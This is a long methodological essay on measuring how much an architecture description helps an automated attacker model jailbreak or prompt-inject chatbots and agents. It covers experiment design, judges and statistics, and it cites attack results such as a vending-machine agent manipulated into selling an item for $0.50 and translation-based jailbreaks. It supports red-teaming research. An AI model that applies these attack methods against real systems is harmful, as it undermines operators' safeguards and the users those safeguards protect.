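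A detailed description can also help the attacker get feedback without taking risks. In one test, GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. After trying many messages in the simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, one of which was to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. We can't tell from this test how much the description alone helped. But building a realistic simulation requires knowing a good deal about the target, and a sufficiently detailed description could give an outsider that knowledge. The outsider could then build a copy and make most of their mistakes there, as long as it behaved enough like the real system.

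## Designing a fair comparison

An evaluator who owns the test systems can separate the effect of an architecture description from the effects of feedback, planning and extra attempts. They can build the targets, write the descriptions, and run the same attacker model with and without the descriptions while changing nothing else.

### Defining the gain

A description gain belongs to a particular attacker, set of targets, type of description and attempt budget. Write r(t,d) for the share of goals that the attacker achieves on target t, within the budget, when it has description d. Then

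G = average over targets t of [r(t, its own description) − r(t, no description)].

A usable result reads something like "With 25 queries per goal, a one-page list of components raised this attacker model's success by 6 points, averaged over four customer-service chatbots." Changing the query budget, the description, the attacker model or the set of chatbots changes what G measures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless use of attack success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. In one case they found in the jailbreak literature, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but Generation Exploitation used the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got one reply. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B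 up to 50 times each, at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier survey had reached 88% on that model, as scored by a different judge.

The gain depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so it's better to report it for several numbers of attempts than for one. For instance, CRAFT's lead over the version without its policy analyser was 15 points when Nakash and colleagues counted single runs, and 10 points when they counted scenarios with at least one success in four runs.

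### The arms of the experiment

Suppose the evaluator builds two test chatbots for the ride-hailing company. Target A has a strict input filter and a short system prompt. Target B has no input filter, but has a long system prompt and an output filter. The two should differ in ways that call for different attacks. The attacker's goals are the same for both, such as getting a refund above the cap or making the chatbot reveal a planted code.

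Before the main test, the evaluator should check that each goal is possible. AgentDojo does this by giving the attacker's task to the agent as an ordinary user request. If the chatbot can't issue refunds at all, every attacker fails at that goal, and including it only shrinks the measured gain from describing the architecture.

The attacker model then attacks each target under five conditions, or arms:

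| Arm | What the attacker reads besides its task | What a comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No description | Nothing | – |
| Neutral text | Unrelated text as long as the description | The effect of a longer prompt |
| General advice | How operators usually defend chatbots | The value of thinking about defences at all |
| Mismatched description | An accurate description of the other target | The effect of concrete detail, right or wrong |
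| True description | An accurate description of this target | The value of having the right details |

The gain G is the difference between the last arm and the first, and the arms in between help explain it. Neutral text matters because extra material in the prompt can distract an attacker model, as the published papers may have done in AutoAdvExBench. If the true description beats neutral text but not an empty prompt, its content is useful but its length is hurting the attacker's performance, so a shorter version might work better.

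The general advice should cover the places where defences are usually put, without saying which ones this target has. A capable attacker model may already know all of it, in which case this arm will score about the same as neutral text, but a weak model may gain a lot. Without this arm, the evaluator could credit the architecture description with an improvement that general advice would also have produced.

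A mismatched description has to be as believable as the true one. The simplest way is to use the real description of another target, in the same format and at about the same length. The attacker's instructions should introduce both descriptions in the same words. If only one comes with a warning that it may be out of date, the experiment also measures the effect of the warning.

A further run uses no attacker model and repeats the plain request up to the same limit, to show whether the attacker model contributes anything. In *SoK*, Ministral-8B complied with 55.2% of plain requests but only 24.8%, on average, after an attack had reworded them. If a description improves the results of an attacker whose rewording lowers compliance in this way, it may only be recovering some of the compliance that the rewording lost.

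### Equal conditions

The attacker model, its version, its sampling settings and the target's settings have to be the same in every arm. Every arm also has to give the attacker the same kind of feedback. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), the attacker receives a score after each attempt, along with the agent's full reply, any tool calls it made, and ready-made guidance that depends on the score. If that guidance mentioned the filter only in the informed arm, the attacker would receive part of the description again after every failure.

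Planning steps are easy to overlook. An evaluator who adds a description of the architecture will often also have the attacker model read it and write a plan. The generic attacker then needs to write a plan too, based on the goal alone.

Attackers given the same number of queries can still use different numbers of tokens. If the attacker model rereads a 2,000-token description in each of 25 rounds, it processes 50,000 more tokens per goal than an attacker without one. A cap on total tokens would instead leave the informed attacker with fewer rounds. The neutral text solves most of this problem because it uses as many tokens as the description. The evaluator should still limit both queries and tokens, and report how many of each every arm used.

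The arrangement of the attempts matters as well as their number. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna. The rewriting attack, which ran five separate searches of up to five rounds, succeeded on 64% of goals, while DeepInception, a fixed fictional scenario, succeeded on 32% with one reply. With only one search of up to five rounds, rewriting fell to 16%, and with five replies, DeepInception rose to 66%. So an informed attacker that runs five short conversations isn't comparable to a generic attacker that runs one long one, even if both send 25 messages.

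### Tuning both attackers

The generic attacker's instructions should be revised as carefully as the informed attacker's. Evaluators are usually interested in the description, so they rewrite the informed attacker's instructions until they work and leave the generic attacker with a first draft. The measured difference between the two then reflects the extra rewriting as well as the description. A simple rule is to allow the same number of revisions for each attacker and to stop all revisions before the main test begins.

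Evaluators need to revise the instructions using a separate set of goals from the test goals. If they adjust the instructions after seeing which test goals failed, they are fitting them to those goals. The informed arm has more text to adjust, so it gives them more opportunity to do this. Near-duplicate goals can cause the same problem. If "refund a cancelled trip" is used for tuning, "refund a late trip" probably shouldn't be a test goal. Success during practice is a poor substitute for a test on new goals, as Mao and colleagues showed.

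Luo and Han give each attack a fixed number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each. The same rule works here. If the evaluator tries five wordings of the description and counts a goal as achieved when any of them works, those five wordings have to share one budget, and the generic attacker should also get five wordings.

### The crossed design

With two targets and two descriptions, the evaluator can attack each target with each description. Let a be the description of A and b the description of B, so that r(A,b) is the success rate on target A with B's description. The part of the gain that depends on the match between description and target is

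S = [r(A,a) + r(B,b) − r(A,b) − r(B,a)] / 2.

Here is an invented case:

| Target | No description | A's description | B's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 47% |
| B | 40% | 44% | 50% |

The two targets average 52.5% with their own descriptions, a total gain of 12.5 points, and 45.5% with each other's. S is therefore (55 + 50 − 47 − 44) / 2 = 7 points, and the other 5.5 points come from having any description at all.

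The formula cancels two differences unrelated to whether the description matches the target. If A is easier to attack than B, r(A,a) and r(A,b) rise equally, and the formula subtracts one from the other. If A's description is better written than B's, r(A,a) and r(B,a) rise equally and also cancel. In a test with only one target, a well-written description could look like a well-matched one.

The other arms show what makes up the 5.5 points. Suppose the average is 39% with neutral text and 43% with general advice. Then the longer prompt lowered the average by 1 point, the advice raised it by 4, and the concrete detail in the other target's description raised it by another 2.5. Some of that detail may be true of both targets. If A and B have the same output filter, B's description gives the attacker correct information about A's filter, and S excludes any gain from it. S therefore tends to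 be smaller for pairs of similar targets.

S can also be larger than the total gain. If the mismatched descriptions had led the attacker to target the wrong component and lowered its average success to 32%, S would be 20.5 points, while the total gain would still be 12.5. Eight of those 20.5 points would be harm from the wrong text, which an evaluator could detect only by including the arm without a description. An evaluator who reports S alone could make an ordinary description look very valuable by comparing it with a badly misleading one.

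The cancelling works in percentage points, so it can fail when one target is much harder than the other. Suppose the generic attacker succeeds 50% of the time on A and 5% on B. A's description contains good general advice that triples the odds of success on any target, while B's description does nothing. Success is then 75% on A and 13.6% on B with A's description, and stays at 50% and 5% with B's. S is 8.2 points, although in terms of odds neither description helps more on its own target than on the other. Choosing targets with similar starting rates avoids most of this problem. Otherwise, the evaluator can replace each rate r in the formula with ln(r / (1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds, which gives zero here. In the 7-point case, by this measure, the odds of success were about 1.3 times as high with the matching description as with the other target's description.

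With only two targets, the result may depend on how those two differ. Testing six targets with every description would take 36 combinations, but 12 are enough if the evaluator arranges the targets in a circle and attacks each one using its own description and the next target's. Each target and each description then appears in one matched pair and one mismatched pair, so differences between targets and between descriptions cancel when the two kinds of pair are compared.

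### When the attacker refuses

The main result should count an attacker model's refusal as a failure, because the person who asked for the attack gets nothing. The study should also report each arm's refusal rate, since describing the architecture may itself change how often the attacker refuses.

Comparing success rates after dropping refusals can mislead, because the two attackers may have refused different goals. In a hypothetical test with 100 goals, half sound mild and half sound alarming. The generic attacker attempts them all and achieves 30 of the mild goals and 5 of the alarming ones. The informed attacker refuses every alarming goal and also achieves 30 of the mild ones. With refusals dropped, the informed attacker appears 25 points better (60% against 35%), but over all 100 goals it does 5 points worse (30% against 35%). On the mild goals, which both attempted, they do equally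 well, so the description changed only which goals the attacker attempted.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether a refusal by the attacker model counts as an attempt. A refused draft never reaches the target, so it uses no queries, and an attacker with unlimited redrafts can get around its own refusals by using more tokens. Allowing the same fixed number of redrafts in every arm limits this.

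### Descriptions that contain the answer

An architecture description should cover how the target is built, not how to attack it. For example, it can list the four topics the input filter checks for, but it shouldn't mention that the filter overlooks refunds, because that is the result of someone else's search for weaknesses. An evaluator who knows the weak point can easily give it away through emphasis. One safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen any attack results fill in the same form for every target, with the same headings and about the same number of words under each.

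A simulated attacker is more likely to have facts that no outsider would have when one program writes the whole test. *AutoRedClaw* uses a language model to write the user's task, the attacker's plan and the files in the test environment, so it limits what the attacker may know. The goals also need checking, because a goal that names a hidden component gives the generic attacker part of the architecture description.

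If the goal is to extract a secret, the description given to the attacker must not contain it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that asking a model to repeat harmful text reveals no meaningful new weakness. Similarly, an attacker that has read the system prompt could get the target to repeat a line from it, and a careless judge would record a leak. The evaluator can avoid this by planting a random code in the target as the secret and leaving it out of the description.

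### Judging without knowing the arm

A judge who knows which attacker had the description may expect that attacker to do better, so the judge should see the goal and the target's reply, but not the attacker's instructions or reasoning. The attacker's message can also show whether it had the description, for instance by mentioning a filter, so it's best to leave the message out unless the reply makes no sense without it.

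For many goals, a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Hofer and colleagues guide the search with a language model that scores the agent's first reply from 1 to 10, but they count an attack as successful only if a program finds that the agent carried out the action, such as sending an email. This also keeps the judge that guides the attack separate from the one that decides the result. Nguyen and colleagues used one model for both roles in some attacks, which they acknowledge as a weakness. An attacker that gets feedback from the final judge may learn what that judge scores highly.

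When the goal is harmful text, checking replies for refusal phrases is not enough to tell whether an attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English.

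A judge's mistakes affect the gain even when nobody is biased. Following Chouldechova and colleagues, if a judge catches a share c of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, then

measured success rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If the judge catches the same share of successes (c) and wrongly passes the same share of failures (f) in both arms, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by c − f. With the error rates that Chao and colleagues reported, the PAIR judge would show less than half of a real gain on single replies. Unequal errors are worse because they can produce a measured gain when there is no real one. Suppose both attackers truly succeed 30% of the time and the judge catches 90% of successes in both arms. The informed attacker's messages lead to long replies full of company terms, and the judge wrongly passes 15% of its failures, compared with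 5% of the generic attacker's. The measured rates are then 37.5% and 30.5%, a false gain of 7 points. Checking a sample of replies from each arm by hand would reveal the difference in error rates, but a single accuracy figure for the judge would not.

The judge's false passes distort the results more when attackers get more attempts. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed replies, and these errors are independent, an attacker that fails all 25 attempts still has about a 40% chance of being credited with reaching the goal.

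Rando and colleagues warn that if one of the target's filters resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly, because it blocks exactly the replies that the judge would have counted as harmful. This could hide any gain from describing the architecture. An attacker that knows about the output filter may learn to get harmful replies past it, but if the judge misses the same replies, it will count those successes as failures.

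### Targets that change during the test

Rando and colleagues note that companies update commercial models without announcing it. If the generic attacker runs on Monday and the informed attacker on Thursday, the measured gain will include the effect of any update on Wednesday. The evaluator should use fixed versions where possible, and mix trials from all arms in random order so that any change affects every arm. The evaluator can also check whether the target has changed by sending the same small set of messages at the start, middle and end of the test.

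The test can also change the target. A chatbot with memory may carry information from one attacker's conversation into the next, and an operator that improves its filter using recent traffic may block attacks in the second arm because of what it learned from the first. Each attack should therefore start from a fresh copy of the target.

### Controls in the published studies

The table covers eight studies that vary what an attacker knows, or that test an attacker with a description.

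| Study | Attacker without the information | Mismatched information | What else differs or is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, Uber's filter | No; all know the general architecture | No | Budgets and refusals by level not reported |
| Nakash and colleagues, CRAFT | Yes, but it may still have the full policy when it plans | No | Prompts and planning steps |
| Nasr and colleagues, MELON | Yes | No | Length of the attacker's prompt |
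| Hofer and colleagues, user's task | Yes, for the task; all know the agent's design | No | One attack per task, or one for many tasks |
| He and colleagues, AttriGuard | Only fixed attacks | No | Feedback and number of attempts |
| Sakib and colleagues, medical questions | Yes | No | Attack texts, questions and number of attempts |
| Yang and colleagues, task keywords | Yes | No | Each attack ran only once |
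| Alizadeh and colleagues, names | Yes | Yes | No attacker model reads the names |

Some of these gaps follow from the study's purpose. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, and they state that they aren't measuring how hard that is. A mismatched description would have been of little use to them.

None of the eight studies in the table shows what an attacker model does with a believable description of the wrong system. The only one that used wrong information put it directly into a fixed message. This is a serious gap when measuring how much an accurate description helps. The MELON test would be the easiest to extend, by rerunning the same search with the paper and code of a different defence.

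## Counting successes and stating uncertainty

Which attacker looks better can depend on how the evaluator counts successes, even when the experiment's arms are well matched. If the attackers are tested on too few goals, the difference between them could be luck.

### Three ways to count

In a hypothetical test, two attackers get up to five attempts at each goal, with one query per attempt. The informed attacker always uses the attack that its description of the chatbot suggests, which works every time on half the goals and never on the other half. The generic attacker has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the goal.

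| Measure | Informed attacker | Generic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 50% | 30% |
| Success within five attempts | 50% | 83% |
| Average queries to first success, achieved goals only | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Average queries used, with five for each unachieved goal | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Success per attempt matters most to an outsider who loses their account after one failure, while an operator who wants to find as many problems as possible before release cares more about success within five attempts. The number of queries measures effort, but it can favour either attacker, depending on how the evaluator treats the goals an attacker never achieved. Leaving those goals out makes an attacker that succeeds only on easy goals look more efficient than it is.

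The ranking of real attacks can also change with the number of rounds. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on 100 goals against Mistral-7B, a small open model, with each of its three styles of persuasion. After two rounds, role play had succeeded on 42% of goals and logical appeal on 31%. After three rounds, logical appeal was slightly ahead, 55% to 53%.

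Two attacks can have the same success rate per attempt and very different rates over many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 models 49 times each and varied how randomly the models chose their words. About 20% of single replies were successes at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

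### Success within k attempts

If an attacker ran n times on a goal and succeeded c times, the usual estimate of its chance of at least one success in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c,k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. Suppose the attacker succeeded once in four runs, and k is 2. There are six possible pairs of runs, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 1/4)² gives 44%. It is too low on average, because it treats the observed success rate as exact. The evaluator works out pass@k for each goal and then averages over the goals.

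Nakash and colleagues used this estimator with four runs per scenario. The attacker learned nothing from earlier runs, so pass@4 estimates the result of four fresh starts. To measure an attacker that revises its approach after each failure, the evaluator can instead treat a whole search as one run, or record the query on which each goal first succeeded.

With GPT-4o as the attacker, counting success within four runs instead of per run raised CRAFT's lead over the naive customer from 1.3 points to 15 against DeepSeek-V3, but cut it from 15 points to 5 against GPT-4o-mini. Plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of queries, with one line for each arm, avoids the choice of k. Readers can find the success rate at any query budget, or the number of queries needed to reach a given success rate, and unachieved goals stay in the total.

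### Counting distinct weaknesses

Two attackers that each achieve 30 of 100 goals may achieve the same 30, or as many as 60 between them. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reporting "union coverage", the share of goals that at least one version of an attack achieved. On Mistral-7B, the best of nine versions of PAIR achieved 69% of goals, and all nine together achieved 88%. For an attack that teaches the model a code and then makes requests in that code, the best of 36 versions achieved 81%, and all 36 together achieved every goal.

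Some of this extra coverage comes from extra attempts. With three queries per goal, PAIR's best style had a 69% success rate when it revised its prompt over three rounds. Running each of the three styles for one round also takes three queries per goal, but had a 48% success rate.

The same caution applies to an architecture description. If an attacker given the description achieves 12 goals that the generic attacker missed, the evaluator should run the generic attacker again and count how many goals it achieves that it missed the first time. If it achieves 10, most of the 12 may be due to the extra run rather than the description.

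Counting achieved goals can also overstate how many weaknesses an attacker found. An attacker might achieve ten refund goals all because the chatbot never checks the refund cap. To count weaknesses, the evaluator can group successes that a single fix would prevent, preferably without knowing which attacker produced them. An attacker that achieves eight goals through five different weaknesses may be more useful to the operator than one that achieves 20 through the same weakness.

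### How uncertain CRAFT's gain is

CRAFT, which plans its attacks around the airline's policy, succeeded in 70.0% of 80 runs, compared with 55.0% of 80 for the version without its policy analyser. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be

15 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 80 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 80)

or about 0 to 30 points.

The runs were not independent, because each arm had 20 scenarios with four runs each. If a scenario is easy, all four of its runs are likely to succeed, so the later runs add less information than runs of new scenarios would. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

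design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The interval becomes √2.5, or about 1.6, times as wide, and runs from about −8 to +38 points. The experiment is then compatible with a large benefit from the policy analyser and also with some harm.

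A correlation of 0.5 seems about right. The published pass@k figures determine how many scenarios had each number of successes from zero to four, and these counts imply correlations of about 0.58 for CRAFT and 0.48 without the analyser. CRAFT succeeded in all four runs of 11 scenarios and in none for three others.

Both attackers faced the same 20 scenarios, so an evaluator could narrow the interval by subtracting one attacker's success rate from the other's in each scenario and using the spread of the differences. This removes variation that comes from some scenarios being easier than others for both attackers. If the two attackers' success rates had a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the interval would be about −2 to +32 points. With a perfect correlation, it would be about +8 to +22, and the gain would be clearly above zero. Nakash and colleagues don't publish results for each scenario,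 so readers can't do this calculation. All of these intervals are rough with only 20 scenarios.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because it adds precision without requiring more questions if the models tend to get the same questions wrong. He also found that accounting for shared passages in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled the standard error. Attack goals can be related in the same way, for instance if 15 of them are variations on getting an undeserved refund.

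Published error bars often don't account for such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The correct intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### How many goals a test needs

Suppose the informed attacker truly succeeds on 65% of goals and the generic attacker on 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, with one run per goal and no pairing, each arm needs about

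n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 372

independent goals. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of goals.

It is tempting to run a small set of goals many times instead. But reruns only give a more precise success rate for the goals already in the test. If those goals happen to suit the informed attacker, they still suit it on the hundredth run. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same goal, the requirements are:

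| Runs per goal | Goals per arm | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372 | 372 |
| 4 | 233 | 932 |
| 10 | 205 | 2,050 |
| Unlimited | 186 | – |

Running each goal four times instead of once reduces the number of goals needed by about a third, but requires two and a half times as many runs in total. The test needs at least 186 goals, however many times each is run. With CRAFT's 20 scenarios run four times each, an unpaired comparison would need a difference of about 34 points to detect it 80% of the time. Unlimited reruns would lower this only to about 31 points.

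Reruns are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes much of the variation between goals. They are also enough for an operator who cares only about the exact goals in the test, but not for claims about other goals. Similarly, testing a thousand goals on two target chatbots gives only weak evidence about a third.

### Floors and ceilings

If both attackers fail at everything, the measured gain is zero whether or not the description is useful. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built a way to detect this problem into their tests of filters. Their attacker tried to get chatbots to disclose planted secrets, among other goals. One of the filters was deliberately weak and asked a small model a single yes-or-no question about each message. The table compares it with a three-stage filter that used the same small model:

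| Filter | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deliberately weak | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

The top row shows no successful attacks on any of the three models with the three-stage filter. Against Gemini, no attack succeeded with the weak filter either, so that zero is no evidence that the three-stage filter did anything. The zero for Ministral is informative because the weak filter let through 21 successful attacks in 30 rounds. Shen and colleagues identified the models afterwards from server logs, and the match for Gemini is less certain than the other two.

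They also recorded whether the filter or the model stopped each attack. In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal filter had a defence rate of 100%, although it blocked nothing and the model refused every time.

A single result of 0% can also be luck. The 13.3% for GPT-4o is the average of three runs of the same test, which gave 20%, 0% and 20%. Even zero successes in 30 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. ACEA's attacker could learn from one round to the next, so its 30 rounds were not independent.

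A success rate already at its maximum hides differences in the same way. GPT-4o with CRAFT succeeded against Qwen2.5 at least once in four runs in all 20 scenarios, so describing the chatbot's architecture could not have improved that result. The success rate per run was 80%, which left some room for improvement.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by running a pilot on separate goals and choosing targets on which the generic attacker succeeds perhaps 20% to 80% of the time. The test should keep one deliberately weak target, to show that the attackers can succeed at all. Weakening a strong target through its instructions may not be enough. In ACEA, telling the GPT-4o chatbot to be more permissive left success at 10.0%, about the same as before, whereas switching to Ministral raised it to 70.0%. A gain measured on a weak target also may not carry over to the strong one that the operator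 uses.

### Judge errors

The intervals so far assume that the judge is always right. Equal error rates in both arms shrink the measured gain, so the test needs more goals. With the PAIR judge's error rates, true rates of 65% and 55% would be measured as about 37% and 32%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,670 goals per arm instead of 372.

Testing more goals doesn't help if the judge's errors differ between the arms, because a larger sample only makes the false gain look more certain. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet according to a ChatGPT judge.

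If people check a sample of replies from each arm, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

where c and f are again the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge counts as successes. The correction makes the interval wider as well as moving the estimate. If c is 90% and f is 10% in both arms, a measured gain of 8 ± 6 points becomes 10 ± 7.5, and uncertainty about c and f widens it further.

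### Choosing the winner after seeing the results

An evaluator who tries several versions of an attack and reports the best score will usually overstate how well the attack works. Suppose ten wordings of the informed attacker's instructions all have a true success rate of 40%, and the evaluator tests each on its own 100 goals. The best of the ten will score about 47% on average, by luck. If a generic attacker has the same true success rate but only one wording, the description will appear to add about 7 points. The false gain is smaller if all ten wordings are tested on the same goals, because an easy set of goals then raises all their scores equally.

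Maple and colleagues measure how far the best version of an attack is from a typical one. The coded attack's best version scored 81% on Mistral-7B, but its 36 versions averaged only 16%. Much of that gap reflects real differences between versions, because some settings barely worked. As Maple and colleagues accept, the best result is still a reasonable measure of what an attacker could do after a long search. But an attacker that has to choose a version in advance may do much worse.

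Bhatti and Vaddina measured a similar effect in tests of routers, which choose a model to answer each request. Evaluators compare a router with the safest single model, and some pick that model by looking at the test results. On the safety benchmark HELM, picking it this way instead of on training data made its rate of harmful answers look 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower when the test requests were a random sample. The difference was 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points when the test requests came from categories held out of the training data.

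Picking the comparison model in hindsight also changed the result. With categories held out, the router did worse on average than the model picked in hindsight, but slightly better than the model picked on training data. The effect was large only on HELM. Three of the seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had specified in advance.

The same applies to attacker prompts. Choosing a wording on separate practice goals avoids hindsight, but to claim that the wording works for other kinds of goals, the evaluator has to test it on other kinds of goals. A wording chosen on refund requests may be a poor choice for extracting customer data, and the evaluator would not discover this by randomly splitting refund goals into practice and test sets.

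Comparisons between arms raise the same problem. Five arms form ten pairs, and if none of the differences were real, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those the evaluator doesn't report. The evaluator can instead name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

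### What counts as meaningfully better

With enough goals, even a gain of half a percentage point would be statistically significant, so the evaluator also has to decide how large a gain would matter. The threshold could be a number of percentage points at a fixed budget, or a reduction in queries, such as needing half as many to reach half the goals. It could also be finding one serious weakness that the generic attacker misses in several full runs. The choice depends on the goals and on how much work it takes to write descriptions and keep them current. Two extra percentage points on goals that expose payment details may matter more than ten on goals that produce off-topic answers.

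Suppose the threshold for a meaningful gain is 10 points and each arm has 372 goals, which gives a margin of about 7 points either way at success rates near 60%. A measured gain of 20 points has an interval of 13 to 27, so it is meaningful. A gain of 2 points has an interval of −5 to +9, which rules out a meaningful gain. A gain of 12 points has an interval of 5 to 19, so it is probably real but may be too small to matter. CRAFT's interval of −8 to +38 would be consistent with a loss, no difference or a meaningful gain, so it would be wrong to call the result either "no difference" or a success.

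The evaluator has to fix the threshold, the budget, the judge and the main comparison before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who measures a gain of 6 points can set the threshold at 5 or at 10, depending on which result they hoped for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this rule by fixing in advance how small a difference has to be to count as none.

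The same study also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Researchers testing architecture descriptions can do the same by running the generic attacker twice during the pilot. If the two runs differ by 8 points, the test is too small to use a 5-point threshold.

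## Which attacker a safety test should assume

The same chatbot can look safe against an attacker model given no information about it and unsafe against one given its documentation. An evaluator who can run only one test has to choose between them, and security researchers disagree about which is better. Some would give the attacker every detail, because secrets leak and a defence should still work when they do. Others would give it only what a real attacker could find out, because a test should resemble the threat the chatbot faces.

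### The case for full knowledge

The argument for assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the system comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher must remain secure even if an enemy steals the system. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines this as the rule that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from these two rules that any secret can become a point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

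Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers what to assume, and they can follow it without publishing anything. Its supporters can also accept that hiding a design has some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, agree that a well-protected system may be harder to attack if its design is also secret. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it can give the owner a false sense of security and designs that outsiders can't examine tend to be weaker.

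Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a chatbot means testing it against an attacker that has the system prompt, the filter's rules and a description of the architecture. If the chatbot resists that attacker, a leak of this information is not an emergency. If it resists only an attacker without this information, its safety depends on the secrecy of documents that many employees can probably read. The description gain therefore estimates how much of the protection depends on secrecy, and a defence that met the principle would have a gain of about zero. A gain of zero doesn't prove that a defence meets the principle, because attacks that always fail or always succeed also produce it.

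### Where a chatbot differs from a cipher

A good cipher stays secure when its design is public because its key is still secret. An attacker who knows everything except a 128-bit key still has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys to try, and if the key leaks, the owner can pick another at random. A filter that applies written rules has no comparable key to stop an attacker from exploiting its mistakes. In a benchmark test by Pal and colleagues, Uber's filter let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked.

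Replacing a leaked list of rules also helps less than replacing a leaked key. A new key is unrelated to the old one, but a new list for the ride-hailing chatbot still has to permit questions about trips, fares and refunds, so the old list remains a fairly good guide to the new one. Replacing a list takes longer, too. Uber can change one without redeploying its software, but each new version has to pass offline tests, a human review, a trial run that doesn't affect customers and a limited rollout.

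Some defences rely on a secret that the operator can't replace. Once attackers know about MELON's second run, for example, the operator can't create a new secret without building a different defence.

Disclosure may even make a filter less effective. Hall and colleagues discuss this problem under Goodhart's law: people learn to game a measure once they know decisions depend on it. They know of no good parallel in security research. They still see important benefits in openness about such measures, since anyone who analyses a system without them will probably misunderstand how it works.

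A full-knowledge test of a filter measures the attacker's success rate, and the operator has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The test can't show that disclosure is harmless the way it can for a cipher.

### The case for a realistic attacker

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls robustness against an attacker with complete access too high a bar in many scenarios. It treats such robustness as an aspiration and recommends concentrating on attackers who lack access to key parts of the defence. One of its arguments is that someone with the model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they could retrain the model to remove its safety training. That is a good reason not to assume access to the weights, but it doesn't apply to an architecture description, because an attacker who has read the filter's rules still has to get a message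 past the filter.

*AutoRedClaw* has some of the most detailed rules on what a realistic attacker may know. Its attackers, who plant instructions for software agents, may use public knowledge about an application, the common abilities of agents, standard workflows, and anything visible where they plant their text. They may not use private messages, hidden prompts, internal defences, or details of how the agent's tools and memory work. They may mention a particular order number only if they could plausibly have seen it. They also need a believable way to deliver the text, so they can send an email or post a comment, but they can't edit a trusted website unless the scenario explains how they gained access.

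Even with these rules, some attacks include information about the target. They name the file that the agent should change, which different agent systems keep in different folders. The test software fills in the correct location for each system. A real attacker could look up the location for a widely used open-source agent, but would first need to know which agent the victim had. The instructions for writing the tests call for an explanation of how the attacker could know this.

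An attacker with limited knowledge can still do harm. In one set of 30 tests, planted text succeeded 7 times against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and 5 times against Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attackers described as "realistic" can differ greatly. Wallace and colleagues also say they designed GPT-Red's training to represent a realistic attacker. In a typical task, GPT-Red can replace one search result or change a few unimportant files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. But it sometimes sees a full record of what the target did, which seems to conflict with *AutoRedClaw*'s instruction to treat the victim as a black box.

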